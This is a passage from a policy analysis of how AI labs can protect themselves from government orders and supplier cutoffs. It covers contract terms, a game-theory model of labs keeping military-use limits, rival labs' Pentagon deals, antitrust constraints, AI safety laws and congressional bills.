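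A contract can still say how the supplier has to obey. It could require the supplier to show the lab the order at once, unless the law forbids that, to cut off only what the order covers, and to restore service as soon as a court blocks it. It could also require the supplier to ask for a delay or let the lab challenge the order in its place. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a party that uses an order as its excuse is already expected to have tried in good faith to avoid it where appropriate, but a written duty would leave less to argue about. Big cloud companies have reason to resist a duty to sue, because they would be suing the same officials who buy from them.

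A lab could also ask for a transition period in its contract, during which the supplier would keep the service running at an agreed price while the lab moved elsewhere. The supplier could also agree to help move the lab's data. The European Union has required transition periods in banks' contracts for critical computing services since January 2025. A transition period would protect the lab from a supplier that simply wants its machines back, but not from a power failure at the supplier's data center.

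Arbitration could enforce these terms faster than an ordinary lawsuit. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, a party that needs urgent help can normally get an emergency arbitrator appointed within one business day. The arbitrator can order the supplier to keep the service running, though the lab may still need a court to enforce the order. An arbitrator has no power over the government. The hearings are usually private, which might make a cloud company more willing to defend itself honestly, but privacy also prevents voters and other labs from learning about official pressure.

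### Three threats

The table shows how well these measures would work against a ban on all dealings between military contractors and the lab, like the one in Hegseth's post; an order to suspend a model, like the June letter; and a supplier that wants its machines back, as SpaceX might.

| Measure | Ban on contractors | Order to suspend a model | Supplier reclaims compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and founders' share | Some help: shareholders cannot force a concession, but customers still leave | Little: any leader must obey, though a secure one can bargain longer | Little: it gives no right to the machines |
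| Several clouds and chip types | Little if every cloud obeys, a lot if some refuse | None: the order binds the lab itself | Strong, if the others have machines to spare |
| The lab's own chips | Some: the models keep running, with fewer customers | None | Strong for the share of work they can carry |
| Cash reserves | Strong: they buy time for a court to act | Some: they pay the bills until the model returns | Some: they help the lab outbid others for scarce machines |
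| Older models in service | None | Some: customers have something to use | Some: smaller models need fewer chips |
| Capacity abroad | Little: most suppliers still need American business | None, and moving the model may break the law | Some, if it belongs to a different supplier |
| Long notice and narrow termination terms | Strong against an informal ban, weak against a lawful one | None | Strong: they give the lab time to replace the machines |
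| Emergency arbitration | Some: it can hold a supplier to its contract | None | Some: useful only if the supplier has broken a term |

These ratings are judgements about a lab of Anthropic's size. A smaller lab may be unable to use several clouds, and may struggle to win a long notice period because a supplier with a queue of customers has no reason to grant one. It should probably start by negotiating narrower grounds for termination, which matter little to the supplier until officials press it to drop the lab, and by saving enough to keep running for the longest time it would need to replace a supplier. Owning chips would come much later.

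On its own, a lab can only reduce the damage from a suspension order. Apart from savings and older models, its best protection is its contracts with customers. These can excuse the lab from penalties when a government order interrupts the service, and can promise customers credit or an alternative model so that they have less reason to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic could both write such terms without involving a supplier. To prevent an unjustified order or end one quickly, a lab needs help from courts, legislators or other labs.

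## What needs others: joint commitments, statutes and limits on officials

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic in February 2026 because other labs were willing to sell to it. Within hours of Anthropic refusing to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes", OpenAI agreed to a deal that included that phrase. If every lab with a good enough model had kept the same limits, officials would have had to accept them, go without the models, or try to compel a lab.

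### Two labs and one buyer

Suppose labs A and B both forbid the use of their models in autonomous weapons, and the military has business worth 4 to offer. It splits the business equally if both labs offer the same terms. If only one lab drops the limit, that lab gets all of it. A lab that drops the limit loses 1, because some staff leave and some customers lose trust. If only one lab keeps the limit, that lab loses 1, because officials punish it.

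| | B keeps the limit | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A drops it | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by dropping the limit whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B keeps the limit, and 1 instead of −1 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both drop the limit and get 1 each, though they would have had 2 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive to drop the limit grows with more labs. If four labs share the business, each gets 1 when all keep the limit, but a lab that drops it alone still gets 3.

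The result changes if a lab loses 2.5 by dropping the limit. A then prefers to keep the limit as long as B does, because it gets 2 instead of 1.5. If B drops the limit, A loses 1 by holding out and 0.5 by following, so it follows. Without the government's penalty, A would get 0 by holding out and would keep its limit even if B dropped its own. In this version, a lab gives way because it fears being the only one to refuse, and a believable promise from the other lab to keep its limit is enough to prevent this.

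The second version probably fits the largest labs better. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth a tiny share of its revenue, while the company said the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars. But a lab may also want officials' goodwill on export licences or model releases, which would make defecting more attractive than the contract alone does.

Repetition can also help. If the labs expect to face the same choice with every new contract, and one defection would end the arrangement, a lab that defects in the first version gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. A lab will therefore hold firm if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. A lab that expects to be far ahead or out of business in two years may value later rounds too little to hold firm.

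The game assumes that the military will buy on the labs' terms if they all insist on them. The military could instead invoke the Defense Production Act, or run a model whose weights anyone can download. Still, officials would find it much harder to call every leading American lab a supply chain risk than to single out one.

### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI relies partly on technical measures to protect them. It provides its models only through the cloud, controls the safety software around them, and involves security-cleared staff in their use. Anthropic had no comparable way to check what the military did with Claude.

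OpenAI's contract is weaker on weapons than its red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen it by changing them. The contract cites a dated directive on testing, but the clause on human control has no date, so it could be read as covering later versions of the rules. OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only deal rules out, but a weapon with a reliable data link might not need one.

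On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. A few days earlier, the Pentagon had reportedly asked Anthropic to allow analysis of the same kind of data. The Pentagon may have cared less about this limit than about who was asking for it, or the public dispute may have made the limit easier to concede.

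Google followed in late April, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the terms as more permissive than OpenAI's, because Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The agreement denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google said it remained opposed to domestic mass surveillance and to autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, called this aspirational language that placed no legal restriction on the Pentagon.

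In 2018, protests by Google's employees led the company to give up Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the new deal, but management went ahead, Fortune (2026) reported. Yet Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A lab may find it easier to turn down one project than to attach a limit to a general contract.

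SpaceX's AI business, xAI, accepted "any lawful purpose" terms for its Grok model before Google did. Nothing reported about xAI's terms suggests they include safeguards like OpenAI's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they hold much the same two red lines, but they have offered the Pentagon different terms. OpenAI did ask the government to offer every lab the terms it had agreed, and told officials they should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

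### Why labs cannot simply agree

American antitrust law may prevent the labs from adopting the obvious remedy, a pact, because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend poor clients, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that their boycott was illegal, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers said better pay would serve their clients' rights.

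The labs would have a better case than the lawyers did, because the labs would be asking for a condition on use rather than more money. The Supreme Court also protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi in 1982. But those boycotters were customers seeking equal treatment, whereas the labs would be competitors agreeing on what to sell. The labs may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

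The Justice Department enforces these rules and can bring criminal charges. Labs that acted together against the Pentagon would therefore give the same administration another way to threaten them, and even a weak case could keep them in court for years.

Labs have several safer options:

- **Separate announcements.** Each lab can publish its own limit and keep it because it sees others doing the same. Acting alike without an agreement is generally legal, but private calls between chief executives about what to refuse could turn it into evidence of one.
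- **Joint lobbying.** Competitors may ask Congress together for a law that binds all of them. They may also ask the government to offer everyone the same terms, as OpenAI did on its own.
- **A technical standard.** An open standards body could define how reliable a model must be before anyone uses it to select targets. Courts usually judge such standards more leniently than a boycott, provided that members remain free to sell products that fail the test.
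- **Permission in advance.** The Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. This is useful for shared safety testing, which officials may welcome, but not for resisting those officials.

Pyzyk argues that Washington should also prefer standards to force. The Commerce Department's AI center has begun an initiative on standards for AI agents. Shared rules for how agents identify themselves and interact could give the government lasting influence. But a standard depends on other countries and companies choosing to adopt it, and they may not if they think officials will use it to punish someone.

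Congress could also exempt an agreement among labs from antitrust law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill from Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, that would let musicians jointly refuse to license their work to generative AI companies. A similar exemption for labs would be harder to justify, because musicians are small sellers facing large buyers, while a few rich labs could use an exemption to fix prices or to deny an elected government something it legitimately needs. Congress could reduce that danger by letting labs jointly refuse only a short public list of uses and by making the exemption expire after a few years. But if Congress agreed with the labs about those uses, it could ban them itself.

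### Laws that hold a lab to its word

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, though they decide most of what it contains.

If an investor wants a lab to skip a test it has promised, the lab can therefore reply that California's SB 53 forbids it. The investor can instead tell the lab to change its framework, which the law allows as long as the lab publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Inventing a reason would be legally risky, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. The lab can still give in to the investor, but it would be difficult to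 do so quietly.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed that June would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have given labs a much stronger reason to refuse anyone who demanded an early release. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

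The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. It requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

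| Law | Main duty | Can the lab weaken its promise? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes, on similar terms | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Only if it still meets the legal standard | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

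At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so a European fine could reach about $2 billion. California's million-dollar fine equals about eight minutes of that revenue. The California law adds pressure mainly because breaking it would be embarrassing and the board would want to avoid that.

On outside testing, SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large lab has to say to what extent it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. If it stopped giving them access, it could comply by reporting that it had stopped.

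None of the three laws would have helped much against Hegseth. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A lab that sells the same model in Europe must still meet its European duties, but it could train a separate version for the Pentagon. American officials might also react badly if a lab cited European law as a reason to refuse them.

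Congress could override the state laws altogether, though the president cannot repeal them by order. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. At the start of August 2026, the only enacted federal AI law in Steptoe's selective tracker concerned sexual images published without consent. Labs would not necessarily be worse off if Congress did override the state laws. If it replaced them with a national duty to follow a published framework, a lab could cite a federal statute to federal officials, who would give it far more weight than a Californian one.

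Labs may respond to all such laws by promising less. If a lab can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but not a vague one, a careful lawyer will recommend making vague commitments. Legislators can limit this by specifying what a framework must cover, as SB 53 does, or by setting a minimum standard, as Europe does. A minimum standard also gives regulators more power over labs, so it needs the same protections against abuse as any other power.

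### Bills to restrain officials

Members of Congress proposed several responses to the Anthropic dispute in 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the Defense Production Act | Rep. Sam Liccardo (Democrat) | Stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse certain harmful uses | A House committee rejected it in March, 16 votes to 25 |
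| AI Guardrails Act | Sen. Elissa Slotkin (Democrat) | Ban three military uses of AI | In committee from March |
| Amendment on supply chain risk | Rep. George Whitesides (Democrat) | Give suppliers notice and a chance to reply | Before a House committee in June |
| Preventing AI Censorship Act | Rep. Harriet Hageman (Republican) | Let citizens sue over official pressure to limit AI | Introduced, as of August |
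| Senate defence bill | Senate Armed Services Committee | Set rules for autonomous weapons and military AI | In talks with the House in October |

Whitesides's amendment deals most directly with what happened to Anthropic. It appears in a package of amendments published by the House Armed Services Committee (2026) and would change section 3252, one of the two statutes that Hegseth used. Before excluding an American supplier, the Pentagon would have to warn it, share the evidence as far as security allowed, and wait 30 days for a reply. The Pentagon could not exclude a supplier under section 3252 for refusing to waive a contract right or accept new terms.

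Giving 30 days' warning could let a dangerous supplier do damage, but this risk is fairly small for a company that the Pentagon has already cleared to handle secrets. The military can also stop using a product in the meantime without calling it a security risk. A larger problem is that the amendment doesn't change section 4713. According to the U.S. Code, that section already requires notice, except when an urgent national security interest justifies acting first. Hegseth could use the section again unless Congress narrowed the exception, for example by making an urgent designation lapse after 30 days unless a full hearing has been held.

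A right to reply within 30 days is too slow for an export order, since Commerce's controls on Fable lasted 18 days. In an emergency, officials may also have to act before giving notice. A better rule would require them to give the lab specific reasons within a day or two and guarantee a hearing before a judge within about a week. Judges can read secret evidence in private. Published reasons could teach attackers how the bypass works, so officials could publish a summary that leaves out those details.

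Judges can only enforce the standard Congress sets, and the D.C. Circuit upheld one designation without finding that Anthropic meant any harm. If Congress required hostile intent, the Pentagon could not designate a careless supplier whose software might fail in battle. Requiring either hostile intent or a specific defect found by testing would cover both hostile and careless suppliers. The Pentagon could not then designate a lab for openly declining to remove a limit, but it could still refuse to buy from that lab.

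A ban on penalising a lab's unrelated business would have ruled out Hegseth's order to contractors more clearly than any change in procedure. But Congress sometimes wants to use contracts to control a company's other business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to a Senate provision that would restrict share buybacks and dividends at any company with a Pentagon procurement contract. The ban should therefore apply to officials who act without a statute, and allow exceptions where a business tie is itself dangerous. Enforcement would be difficult because, as Judge Lin pointed out, officials can punish a contractor quietly. Letting the contractor and the lab sue, and protecting officials who disclose instructions to punish, would at least make discovery more likely.

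Liccardo's amendment failed along party lines. According to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, said the Defense Production Act was about managing scarcity, and worried about "undercutting all government authority". He also said that buying something for a use that someone dislikes does not make the government punitive. That is true of a purchase, but the amendment was about blacklisting a seller. His concern that the Act was the wrong place for such a rule is easier to accept, because Hegseth had threatened to use the Act but did not rely on it for the designation.

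### Protecting labs without protecting dangerous models

A law that protects labs from pressure could also protect a reckless one. Whitesides's text covers a supplier's refusal of any kind of contract term, including one that requires a security audit. But it only stops the Pentagon from excluding the supplier because of that refusal. Officials could still decline to buy the product, or exclude it if they had evidence that it was insecure.

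Hageman's bill carries a greater risk. According to Steptoe, it would let citizens sue over a federal employee's efforts to coerce, induce or even "encourage" an AI provider to limit a model's outputs, training or users in ways that violate the First Amendment. An official who asked a lab to block instructions for making a pathogen would probably win such a case, but the risk of being sued might deter officials from asking. The bill also covers only pressure to add limits, not pressure to remove them, so it might help someone who lost access to Fable but not a lab in Anthropic's position in February.

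Protections for labs should depend on how officials act, not on whether they want more safety or less. Officials could still order a lab to fix a flaw shown by testing, if they gave reasons and a quick hearing, but they could not threaten the lab's unrelated customers, even if they sincerely wanted a safer model. This rule would delay some good requests, but officials would keep every power Congress had given them.

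### Writing the limits into law

If Congress bans a military use of AI, no lab has to defend that limit alone. The Pentagon gains nothing by switching suppliers, because it cannot legally use any supplier's model for that purpose. Even a contract for "all lawful purposes" would exclude the banned use.

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 17 March. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance at home, and from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. She told NOTUS that she expected the committee to put it into the annual defence bill (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed similar bans in June.

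The committee chose milder language that mostly followed a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. For other weapons, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from existing Pentagon policy, and operators who can supervise and stop the system. It also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

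In a white paper quoted by Axios, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a requirement for human judgement can become a formality if the person has no time to think. The group wants Congress to write a "five-second rule" into law. Someone defending a ship against incoming missiles might not have five seconds, so a fixed minimum would need exceptions. Testing also matters, but the Senate text gives much of it to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two thirds.

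Congress passes a defence bill every year and can correct one bill's mistakes in the next, which partly answers the reasonable criticism that it moves too slowly for this technology. The House passed its latest version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and the two chambers were still reconciling their texts in early October. That month, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Even if the Senate's rules on weapons become law, a lab that wants to stop the military from analysing purchased data about Americans will probably still need to put that limit in its own contract.
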